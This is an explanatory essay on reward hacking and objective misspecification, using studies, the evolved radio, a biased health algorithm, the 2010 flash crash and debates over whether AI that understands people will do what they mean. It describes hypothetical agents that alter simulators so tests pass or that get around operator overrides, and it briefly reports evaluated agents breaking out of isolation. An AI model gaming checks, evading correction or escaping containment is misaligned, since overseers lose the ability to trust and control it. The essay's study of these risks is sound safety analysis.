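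Other kinds of strength besides size also mattered. Finer control over acceleration in the traffic simulation lowered the true reward, and more infection testing in the COVID simulation lowered it slightly. But stronger optimisation sometimes helped. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so they did better on both, although some agents found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start.

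The results also suggest that leaving a value out is worse than giving it too little weight. Underweighting a value did harm in one of four cases, while proxies that dropped a value, replaced it or measured it in only one place did harm in four of five. But there are only nine cases, and Pan and colleagues chose them to study reward hacking, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary objectives fail.

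Later results are mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger language models hacked coding tests less than weaker ones, though none avoided it completely. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that training directly on the reward widened the gap between the visible score and hidden safety objectives.

The evolved radio that Krakovna cited is an older case that used real hardware. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, a 2002 conference paper by Bird and Layzell, describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator from ten transistors, without the capacitors that engineers normally use. A computer physically wired up each candidate circuit and scored its output. Rewarding only oscillation had failed in preliminary trials, because random circuits almost never oscillate. Layzell therefore also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise, and added a bonus for a steady frequency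 near the target of 25 kilohertz.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. Some other high-scoring circuits instead amplified radio signals from nearby computers that were not part of the experiment, using the circuit board's tracks as an aerial. These signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds that each measurement took, and the score did not require a circuit to generate its own signal. Even some of the real oscillators depended on their surroundings, and stopped working when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

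The program that evolved these circuits was very narrow and had no model of the laboratory or of Layzell's intentions. It was not especially powerful either, but it found a flaw that its designers had missed by trying many circuits and keeping the ones that scored well. The harm was negligible because the circuits did not control anything.

### Danger from competence

Most recorded reward hacking has been similarly harmless. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* and ask when reward hacking would become catastrophic. In their model, a capable agent knows how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome and chooses the policy that maximises a fixed proxy. Both the proxy and the true reward are *consequentialist*, meaning that they depend only on outcomes and not on how the agent brought them about.

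Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *V*†, which lies somewhere between two baselines. The *contemporary value*, *V*₀, is the best average result from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or about what people want. Such a policy is useless but safe. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there. The *primordial value*, *V*, is the best average result when a highly capable agent maximises a reward function unrelated to what people want. For example, a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

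The first theorem concerns how much a proxy would have to convey about people's wishes in order to keep performance above the threshold:

*I* ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*(*V*† ‖ *V* + σ/2)

Here *I* is the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about the true reward, and σ is the standard deviation of the result when the agent pursues the unrelated goal. *D* measures how different two probabilities are:

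*D*(*a* ‖ *b*) = *a* log(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))

The amount of information designers must put into the objective grows with the amount needed to pick out one safe outcome. Here *p* is the chance, averaged over the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. When *p* is small, the designers have to supply a long list of safe outcomes, because any single one will probably be unreachable.

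The size of the bound depends almost entirely on its inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.001 for *V* + σ/2 and a *p* of one in a million, it is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, roughly the size of a small photograph. Marklund and colleagues reach much larger totals. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes, but nobody has measured either quantity.

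The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning how bad one flood is gives no information about the next. People and systems that learn from examples do generalise between similar outcomes. A second theorem relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters and giving every outcome in a cluster the same value. Marklund and colleagues argue that the required information would still be enormous if similar outcomes were about equally attainable, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

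Their account of the source of the danger is more persuasive than the totals. They imagine a coding agent that manages an energy grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A capable agent could reduce outages by loosening the limits, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass, exposing the grid to a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent could not do this, because nobody would accept its changes to the code.

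A third theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, shows that some proxy, optimised to a limited degree, does better than the contemporary value. This holds however few bits the designers can supply, provided that some of the uninformed policies turn out better than others. In the model, a penalty for straying too far from those harmless policies sets the limit. The theorem does not provide a method for finding a suitable proxy and limit.

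### What follows for narrow systems

These results apply equally to narrow and general systems that maximise a fixed proxy, though a general system would probably have more ways to exploit the same error. A scheduling program can only move nurses between cases, whereas a general system with the same objective might persuade patients not to come in. The mathematics therefore supports the premises about omission and optimisation, but the comparison with general systems depends on the premise about holding back.

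Narrowness can protect against harm by limiting a system's possible actions. The damaging trade-off may not be available, as when the cleaning robot could only clean a room or leave it. But a system in a narrow domain can still have many possible actions. A program that controls the speed of a single pump can adjust it continuously, so it may have enough freedom for Skalse and colleagues' theorem to apply.

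Some narrow tasks can also have complete objectives. The rules of chess define everything that matters within the game, so AlphaZero's score for wins, draws and losses omits nothing. An arbitrary goal would make AlphaZero play strange chess, which would do no more harm to the world than the robot's falling over. Marklund and colleagues' two baselines would therefore be the same, and their theorem rules nothing out. The baselines would differ for the water pumps, because an arbitrary goal could leave a city without water. Both programs are narrow, so the difference comes from how much the pumps can affect.

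Designers can easily overestimate how closed a task is. Chess is closed because nothing beyond the board affects the game. Building an oscillator on a workbench looked closed too, but Bird and Layzell's circuit could pick up a radio signal from computers in the room. They point out that a simulated circuit could not have picked up that signal unless someone had simulated it, because a simulation contains only the interactions its designers chose to include.

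The most serious disadvantage of a narrow system is that it cannot predict effects outside its domain. Suppose the water company realises that its pump program might cut off the hospital's water and adds a term for patients' health to the objective. If the program's model covers only pipes, tanks and pressure, it predicts the same health under every plan. The new term then adds the same amount to every plan's score, so it does not change which plan scores highest. The company would also have to extend the model, or express the concern through something the program already represents, such as a minimum pressure at the hospital's connection.

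*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies this kind of error formally. It defines a model of the world as *exploitable* when, even with a correct objective, one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. For large sets of policies, this is as hard to avoid as reward hacking. It is harder to avoid for finite sets, because the conditions that guarantee a useful and safe proxy do not guarantee a useful and safe model. The best protection the paper offers is to limit how far ahead a system plans, so that the damage from such errors stays small.

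### Repairing the objective as errors appear

Designers can correct a system's objective when they see something go wrong, as people do with most software, so they do not have to get it right the first time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can work if, at each check, people choose a proxy made up of the attributes they would gain most from improving at that moment.

In the hospital example, suppose a manager checks the program when eight nurses are on quick cases and two are on serious ones. Another nurse would add about 0.17 to the true value on quick cases and 0.64 on serious cases, so the manager switches the proxy to √*s*₂. The program starts moving nurses back, and the true value rises from 5.66 to its maximum of 7.07 when eight nurses are on serious cases. The two sensitivities are equal at that point, and the manager should stop the program. If nobody does, it will move the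 last two nurses to serious cases, and the true value will fall to 6.32.

The guarantee holds only if the system does not waste resources, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. Without that condition, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the system off at once. People also have to know what they currently care about most, and the system must not interfere with their ability to change the proxy. Finally, people must check the system often enough that, even at its top speed, it cannot change the world beyond the point where the current proxy is a good guide. A weekly inspection may be enough for a program that reassigns one nurse a week, but not for one that reassigns all of them every hour.

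Other methods reduce the need to notice each failure. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system against a set of plausible proxies instead of one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy and proves that, under its assumptions, optimising the corrected proxy does no worse on the true objective than a reference policy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a system that keeps every omitted attribute unchanged. Combined with regular checks, this restriction leads to the best possible state, but the system must protect a long list of things that nobody has written down.

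Marklund and colleagues argue that a capable system can fail in too many ways for anyone to list and exclude in advance, though they agree that designers can usually fix a particular failure once they have identified it. Their argument is convincing for an objective that stays fixed while the system becomes more capable. They leave open whether continually updating the objective, with the system also asking people about outcomes it is unsure of, would prevent catastrophe.

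Repair after the fact fails most clearly when the first failure is irreversible. If a patient dies while all the hospital's nurses are on quick cases, reassigning the nurses comes too late for that patient. There may also be no warning. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the true reward sometimes collapsed abruptly as the networks grew, so one version's good record was little evidence of how the next, more capable version would behave.

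A narrow system with no model of people cannot set out to deceive whoever is checking it, but the people who see the harm may not be the ones who can change the objective. When water pressure drops in the hilltop district, the hospital notices immediately, while the water company may see only a lower electricity bill.

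## How much harm a narrow system can do

The water company is invented, but health systems in the United States made a similar mistake with a real algorithm. Many of them give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. This help is expensive, so they use commercial software to rank patients by how much care they are likely to need. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

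The algorithm was designed to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year from the past year's insurance claims, so it left out any illness on which nobody spends money. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. The algorithm therefore ranked Black patients below White patients who were equally ill, even though its inputs excluded race.

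The researchers had records for almost 50,000 patients at a large academic hospital, which automatically selected anyone above the 97th percentile of the score. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

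The algorithm predicted costs well. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so an audit of the cost predictions would have found little wrong. More accurate cost predictions would not have helped, because the costs themselves were biased. To isolate the effect of the objective, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients that each predictor placed at or above the 97th percentile.

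| What the algorithm predicts | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three targets differ little in the first two columns, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

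Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores would have produced 18.3 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band would have produced 26.9 percent.

The researchers who developed the correction had unusual access to the algorithm's inputs, its objective and the patients' later health. When they contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. In a trial, predicting a mixture of health and cost cut that excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The researchers hoped to build this new target into a later version. The harm came from the algorithm's objective,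 not from anyone's wish to deprive Black patients of care. Its full size is unknown because the study measured who missed out on selection but not what happened to them as a result.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

In the second case, much simpler software did its damage in minutes. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed what followed in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. The New York Times identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, according to *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reprints the staff's summary.

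The selling program's objective was to trade at 9 percent of the market's volume over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". Volume was a proxy for how much the market could absorb, which may be reasonable on an ordinary day, since heavy trading often means plenty of buyers. But worries about European debt had already unsettled the market, and the value of standing offers to buy E-Minis had fallen by 55 percent since the morning.

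High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long, were probably the first buyers. They soon began reselling the contracts, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster just as real demand was disappearing.

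A simplified model shows how such a rule can feed on itself. Suppose that unrelated trading contributes *B* contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells leads to *m* contracts of trading, counting its own sale. If the program sells *S* contracts in one minute, in the next it sells

0.09 × (*B* + *mS*)

When *m* is below about 11, sales settle at a steady rate. Above that, sales grow by more each minute until the program runs out of contracts or the market stops.

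The E-Mini lost about 3 percent in four minutes and another 1.7 percent in the next 15 seconds. Share prices followed. Most shares stayed within 10 percent of their earlier prices, but more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at least 60 percent above or below the prices of a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. Prices began to recover almost at once, and the exchanges later cancelled the most distorted trades. But nobody had stopped the selling program. It ran until about 2:51 p.m. and sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, while prices were rising.

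That detail suggests that the program could do serious damage only in an already fragile market. The same company had made a sale of similar size before, using manual trading and algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the whole sale took 20 minutes. The comparison supports the view that the program's objective was to blame, although traders' nervousness also differed between the two days.

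People still disagree about how far the program was to blame. Fortune (2016) reported that many people criticised the regulators' conclusion and that the exchange contested it. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the records of individual trades and found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell. Their programs were apparently behaving as they did every day, and this also became harmful when buyers were scarce.

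In 2015 the CFTC accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of placing large orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. It alleged that his orders had put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the E-Mini for more than two hours before the crash. He later admitted contributing to the imbalance between buy and sell orders that day, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The harm therefore came partly from a person using software to deceive other traders, as well as from the selling program's incomplete objective.

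### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media companies commonly order posts by predicted engagement, such as the chance that a user will reply to a post or share it. In 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues published an experiment on Twitter (now X). For each participant, they collected the posts the ranking algorithm had chosen and the most recent posts from accounts the participant followed, then asked the participant about both sets. Because each participant judged both sets, differences between users could not explain a difference in how the sets were judged.

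The posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and participants did not prefer the political posts it picked. Its objective did not include whether people were glad to have seen a post. When the researchers instead ranked posts by what participants said they wanted, the hostility fell, though this ranking may also have favoured posts from the participant's own political side.

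Evidence about the effect on society is weaker. Andrew Guess and colleagues found in 2023 that giving Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months did not measurably change their political polarisation. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues later rearranged live feeds on X during the 2024 US election campaign, and people who saw less partisan hostility grew slightly warmer towards the other party. Nobody has stopped engagement ranking in general, although some platforms let users switch to a chronological feed.

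This case fits the argument less well than the other two. A ranking algorithm does model people, but only in a limited way, predicting what they will click rather than what they would endorse. The objective also may not be misspecified from the company's point of view. If a company mainly wants advertising revenue, engagement may serve it well, and the people harmed are users, who had no say in the objective.

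### What could turn such harm into a catastrophe

None of these cases came close to a catastrophe. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a hazard becomes a catastrophe for civilisation only if it has real effects, those effects spread widely, and attempts to intervene fail. For the loss to be permanent, efforts to preserve or rebuild society must also fail. Each step needs its own evidence. The 2010 crash spread from one market to another, but intervention worked within minutes. The health algorithm affected a great many people, but one patient's loss did not cause another's.

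Sienicki and Sienicki's analysis is conceptual, and they don't estimate probabilities. It supports the premise about reach in one respect, because they argue that a system need not surpass people in every field to be hard to control. More limited systems can cause difficulty if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. But they point out that human populations are dispersed and can adapt, so severe disruption is far less than extinction.

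Speed can turn a local error into a large one. In the 2010 crash, the E-Mini lost more than 5 percent in under five minutes, too little time for most traders to check whether their data were correct. A person could not have interrupted the fall as the automatic five-second pause in trading did. The program that triggered the pause was also narrow and had no model of people. Its designers had foreseen that falling prices could set off further falls, and they built it to interrupt them.

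Connections between systems can also carry harm well beyond where it starts. The selling program traded only futures, but other traders bought the cheap futures while selling shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Many firms' trading systems there paused automatically, as designed, so that people could assess the situation. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but together they removed many of the remaining buyers, and the only bids left for some sell orders were token ones of a penny.

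The damage would have been worse if the connected systems had supplied something essential, such as electricity. A power cut can kill people, and that harm cannot be reversed the way exchanges could cancel trades. An electricity controller that cut power to some customers to protect its own equipment might stop the pumps that supply a city's water. This could happen even if its designers never gave it access to the pumps, because the pumps run on the electricity it controls.

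Self-replication needs even less intelligence. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), Davis said it would be foolish to build robots that reproduce themselves cheaply, for the same reason that people should be careful about introducing new species. Rabbits became a problem in Australia because they multiplied without enough predators. He thought superintelligence would probably make such a device harder to build, while a simple one might be quite cheap. The simple one would survive less well, but this would not matter if it could copy itself fast enough.

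The faster the devices copy themselves, the harder they are to stop. If their number doubles every week, one becomes about a million in 20 weeks, and destroying 90 percent of them then sets their growth back by little more than three weeks. The number falls only if people destroy devices faster than the rest can make new ones, which is easiest while there are few of them and hardly anyone has noticed.

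A physical replicator would still need materials and energy, and Davis said that building one was not then technically feasible. Even rabbits were a costly pest, not a threat to human survival. Software copies itself far more easily, as the computer viruses in Krakovna's example do. In either case, the danger comes from someone building a thing that copies itself, through carelessness or malice, and not from a subtle gap in an objective. Davis advised researchers not to pursue this at all.

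### Designs that people carry out

Some narrow systems only produce designs, which people then use. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, described an experiment with a program that proposes new molecules. The program normally penalises molecules that it predicts to be toxic. For a conference on threats from new technology, the researchers changed it to reward predicted toxicity instead. Within hours it had proposed thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons. The researchers did not make any of them.

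The program had no model of the people its molecules might poison, but the experiment is evidence about misuse, because the researchers chose the harmful objective on purpose. Someone could reverse the sign of the objective by accident, but a chemist looking for medicines would probably notice a list of poisons. The predictions of toxicity may also be wrong, and someone would have to make and use a molecule before it could harm anyone.

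Biological design tools, which predict or propose structures such as proteins, raise the same concern. In 2025 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that such tools could help design relatively simple things like toxins, but that none could design a new virus from scratch. They also judged that physically producing a design remained a major obstacle. Later that year, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using AI models to design working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They started from a known virus, so the result does not contradict the National Academies' conclusion, but it suggests that the limit on design may not last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that few biological AI tools have built-in safeguards.

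These assessments mostly concern what a malicious user could do. They do not show that an incomplete objective is likely to lead a biological tool to cause a disaster.

Such an accident is possible, however. Suppose a tool designs a carrier to deliver a gene therapy, and its objective rewards designs that reach the right cells but doesn't penalize those that cause a rare immune reaction. The best-scoring design might be dangerous, even though everyone involved wants to help patients. Laboratory tests and clinical trials would probably catch a common reaction, but a rare one could go undetected until many people had received the treatment.

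### What limits a narrow system

The strongest protection against a narrow system is that it does not plan around people who try to stop it. AlphaZero has no move that prevents someone from unplugging the computer. The selling program would have stopped if its operator had told it to, and the health algorithm did nothing to keep people from changing its target. Davis told AI Impacts that it is not very difficult to design an AI system that cannot prevent people from turning it off. Even Transformer, which stresses the dangers of narrow systems, accepts that loss of control depends on general AI.

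Davis was also confident about autonomous AI in general. In 2019, he put the chance that it would become one of humanity's major problems within 200 years at less than one in a hundred, and thought serious harm from people misusing AI much more likely. At the time, he would have been surprised to see human-level ability across the board within 50 years. He also said that startling progress in machine understanding would shorten his timeline and make the problem harder. A program that could read a simple story and answer questions about it would have impressed him, and chatbots now do this routinely. His argument about off switches depends less on such forecasts, at least for a system that has no representation of its operators.

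A system can still make correction harder without planning to. Suppose the pump program learns from records in which engineers override it whenever the pressure in a district falls below an alarm level. An override raises electricity use, so the program scores best by keeping the pressure just above that level. It has no model of the engineers or the alarm's purpose, and has learned only that electricity use jumps below a certain pressure. The district then has poor supply, but no alarm goes off. Designers can reduce the risk by checking conditions that the program cannot observe, such as customer complaints.

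The second limit is that most of these routes require people to act. Hospitals acted on the health scores, a fund manager started the sale, and a chemist would have to make the poison. Someone could refuse at each point, but people in the process do not always exercise independent judgement. The doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' study could see their patients' records and still corrected little of the algorithm's bias. Human involvement is a safeguard only if the person knows what to look for and has the time and authority to act on it.

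Human involvement also explains how a program with a very small range of actions can have large effects. The health algorithm only produced a number for each patient, but it mattered because many institutions had agreed in advance to let such numbers influence who received help. Those institutions could also have decided to stop using the numbers.

### When stopping comes too late or costs too much

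Davis made two exceptions to his claim that people can turn a machine off. One was a machine that someone malicious had built to resist shutdown. The other requires neither malice nor intelligence. If a system controls the power grid and the grid cannot work without it, then "you're in trouble". People can still turn the system off, but doing so causes a blackout.

The problem arises even when the operators know that something is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a faulty controller has a 5 percent chance each day of causing 1,000 units of damage, and that replacing it requires a blackout that causes 100 units. The operators should accept the blackout on the first day unless they have good reason to expect a less damaging repair soon. If they compare the blackout only with waiting one more day, they will wait, because the expected damage from that day is 50 units. If they repeat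 this reasoning every morning, the chance that the fault has caused the damage within 30 days is about 79 percent.

Real operators would also be unsure whether there was a fault at all. The harm from a blackout is obvious and people would blame them for it immediately, whereas the harm from leaving the system on may be uncertain or fall on somebody else. Sienicki and Sienicki give human dependence and the difficulty of detection among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough.

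The exchange's safeguard worked partly because a five-second pause does hardly any damage, even in a false alarm, so its designers could let a program trigger it without asking anyone. Engineers can sometimes make other systems less harmful to interrupt. For example, operators can disconnect a faulty controller with much less disruption if the grid can run for a while under manual control, or in separate sections with older software. Davis recommended the general principle of designing for failure, as engineers do elsewhere. But spare equipment and trained staff cost money every year, and an owner who installed the controller to save money will be tempted to cut them once the controller seems reliable.

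Shutdown can also come too late, even when it is easy. Switching off the program that designed a harmful molecule doesn't erase copies of the design, and switching off the first self-replicating device doesn't stop the copies already made. People then have to deal with the consequences rather than the system that caused them.

### How far general agents reach

Given similar access, a general agent has more ways to cause harm and to escape correction than any system described so far. It can write software, use tools made for other purposes and communicate with people, so it is not confined to one kind of action, such as placing orders or scoring patients. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating in supposed isolation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sienicki and Sienicki list working across domains, using external tools and carrying out long sequences of actions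 among the properties that could let a local error spread, though they say none of these makes a catastrophe certain. A chatbot with no tools, however, may have less effect on a city than the program that runs its electricity grid.

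## Whether a system that understands people will do what they mean

A general agent's wide reach is less alarming if the agent rarely uses it against people's wishes. The fourth premise is that a system able to foresee an objection will hold back or ask, which would make such use rare. The pump program had no information about hospitals, so it could not foresee that one would object to losing its water, but a system that has learned from millions of documents about hospitals could. The premise is true only if foreseeing the objection also leads the system to leave the water pressure alone.

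### The argument from common sense

Davis told AI Impacts that any intelligence comparable to a person's would need a great deal of common sense. He said a system that had it would realise "that there's no point in turning the world into paperclips", a reference to a well-known thought experiment about a machine given the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. He said such a system also wouldn't commit mass murder to fetch the milk. Davis thought designers only had to make sure that machines understood ethics well enough to avoid doing "spectacularly foolish and evil things", and that nobody had to solve ethics first.

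Davis had made a related argument in *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence* (2015), his review of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argued that a machine that manipulates people expertly must understand what they consider moral, or it will come across as amoral and fail. He could not see why it would then be technically difficult to get the machine to follow that morality.

In an essay excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that a system that pursued one goal and ignored all others would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent one and give it power. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) likewise expected roboticists to build in safeguards, using the same common sense that went into table saws and food processors.

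Pinker's remark about society concerns the good sense of engineers and buyers, whose record is poor. In 2010 a mutual fund company trusted a very large sale to a program that ignored price. Davis's argument is about the machine's own common sense, and that program had none. A speaker for Big Think made the same point about the paperclip scenario, arguing that a machine resourceful enough to chase people down for the metal in their bodies would already understand a lot about the world. If that is right, the most frightening single-minded machines are narrow ones, because only they can be powerful without the knowledge that would make their plans look absurd.

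Richard Loosemore gave the most detailed version of this argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He criticised a scenario in which a superintelligent machine, programmed to maximise human happiness, forces everyone onto a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore argued that such a machine would know its reasoning was fallible, because its abstract concepts have vague boundaries, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut searches short. If its programmers objected that the drip was such an error, the machine could carry on only by treating its own conclusions as beyond question, which Loosemore called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thought no intelligent system could hold that doctrine while knowing that it makes mistakes, and predicted that the machine would redesign itself to be safe.

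This argument confuses two kinds of mistake. The nanny could be wrong about whether the drip produces the highest happiness score, and a fallible machine should take that possibility seriously. But the programmers object that the score was the wrong thing to maximise. If the machine chooses the plan *x* with the highest expected score *S*(*x*), their protest improves its estimate of what they value without changing *S*, so it can admit every error on Loosemore's list and still prefer the drip.

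Loosemore proposed a different kind of machine, which he called a "swarm relaxation" system. In it, many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, so no single goal statement can override everything else. He pointed out that about seven billion people already had intelligence of this kind, whereas nobody had built a general system of the rigid, logical type. Today's language models are closer to his description than to the logical type, since their knowledge is spread over billions of numerical weights. They are therefore a fair test of whether a flexible architecture is enough to make a system do what people mean.

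Loosemore also discussed a safeguard that compares a machine's plans with its programmers' intentions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had warned that a machine might satisfy such a check by rewiring the programmers' brains. Loosemore asked in reply why a machine that must consult its programmers before acting would rewire them first. He has a point if the machine must consult them before every action, but if their approval is only another quantity to maximise, rewiring them is an efficient way to get more of it. A machine's understanding of people does not by itself determine which of these designs it has.

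### A machine that grants wishes

An earlier essay by Yudkowsky, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), describes something close to the ultimate narrow system. His imaginary Outcome Pump contains a tiny time machine that resets events until a specified outcome occurs. It has sensors and can match patterns, but it doesn't understand language or people. Its user sets a reset probability for each outcome. If an outcome normally has probability *p* and the pump resets it with probability *r*, its new probability is proportional to

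*p* × (1 − *r*)

If a fair coin leads to a reset 99 percent of the time on heads and 1 percent of the time on tails, the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

In the story, the user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The user identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, which satisfies the specification because it carries her far from the centre. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each patch excludes one disaster that somebody has thought of, but the user also cares about her health, her state of mind and the family dog. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

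The formula shows that the risk of disaster also depends on how strongly the pump optimises. Suppose an ordinary rescue has one chance in ten, the explosion has one in a million, and the pump never resets the explosion. If the pump resets 99 percent of rescues, a rescue is still 1,000 times as likely as the explosion. If it resets all but one in a billion rescues, the explosion becomes 10,000 times as likely as a rescue. A crude wish may therefore be fairly safe under weak optimisation and deadly under strong optimisation. This fits Marklund and colleagues' result that limited optimisation of a flawed proxy can beat doing nothing useful.

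Yudkowsky's remedy was a genie that shares all of its user's criteria for judging outcomes. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* sets a less demanding target: systems that follow instructions in safe ways. For that purpose, a motivation to reject "options for rogue behavior" matters most, and the essay argues that this leaves much more room for error than giving a system the right long-term goals. A genie that refused to blow things up, and stopped when it found no ordinary way to help, would not need to know how its user ranks the dog against a work by Bach. It would still need to recognise drastic plans and be built to avoid them.

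### Knowing and caring

In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky said that readers had misrepresented his essay as a prediction that superintelligent machines would fail to understand human values. He said the essay was about how much information those values contain, which matters for getting a machine to pursue them. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had drawn the same distinction in 2013, using the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care, in reply to an early form of Loosemore's argument.

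The hospital scheduling program illustrates this. Suppose its designers add a perfect model of what patients and doctors want, but leave the proxy as √*s*₁, which counts only nurses on quick cases. The program can now predict that moving the last nurse will appal everyone, and it moves the nurse anyway, because the prediction adds nothing to any plan's score. To change the choice, the designers must put the omitted attribute into the objective with some weight λ:

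√*s*₁ + λ × 2√*s*₂

At λ = 0, the true value is 3.16, as before. At λ = 0.1, one nurse goes to serious cases and the true value rises to 5. At λ = 1, eight nurses do, and it reaches the maximum of 7.07. Perfect knowledge doesn't raise the true value without some concern, but even a little helps a good deal here. A safe system needs knowledge as well as concern. The pump program had a term for patients' health but no model of patients.

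Bensinger objected to the idea of telling a machine to use what it knows and do what people mean, because programmers would have to write that instruction into the first version of the system, before it is intelligent enough to interpret it. They would have to supply criteria for "friendly" or "what we mean", and a machine that later understood the phrase perfectly would still follow their imperfect criteria.

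In MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), Bensinger replied to Davis that a machine could understand morality without adopting it, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without acquiring them. Davis had compared ethics with computer vision and asked why researchers would solve one and fail at the other. Bensinger answered that people can easily see whether a program is getting better at visual puzzles, but they disagree much more about progress in ethics. He added that a failure in ethics doesn't necessarily make the system less powerful, so its builders don't have to fix it.

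He also considered programming a machine to do what Gandhi would want. If the programmers define "Gandhi" and "preference" themselves, they may get the definitions wrong. If they ask an advanced machine for the definitions, they need some reason to trust its answer. This reply is convincing against the idea that understanding automatically produces good motives, but less so against Davis's claim that people can build moral rules into a machine that understands them, because training might instil the rules without anybody writing a definition.

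### Whether language models changed the problem

Language models revived this question because they learned to discuss morality before they could do much else. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) accepted that MIRI's writers had never thought an advanced AI would fail to understand human values. But he argued that they had expected *value specification* to be difficult, which means producing an explicit function that people can use to rate outcomes. An AI's understanding of values isn't enough for this, because the AI might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 answered when asked whether an outcome was good, and Barnett judged its answers close to an average person's.

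Barnett saw this as progress towards a usable value function, which is a separate problem from getting a machine to care about it. His evidence that MIRI had worried about both problems included a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, also of MIRI, about the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse orders the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Soares called this a "pretty realistic" portrayal of AI and said that Mickey's objective had left out other things he cared about. Barnett did not expect near-future language models to fail dramatically at such a task.

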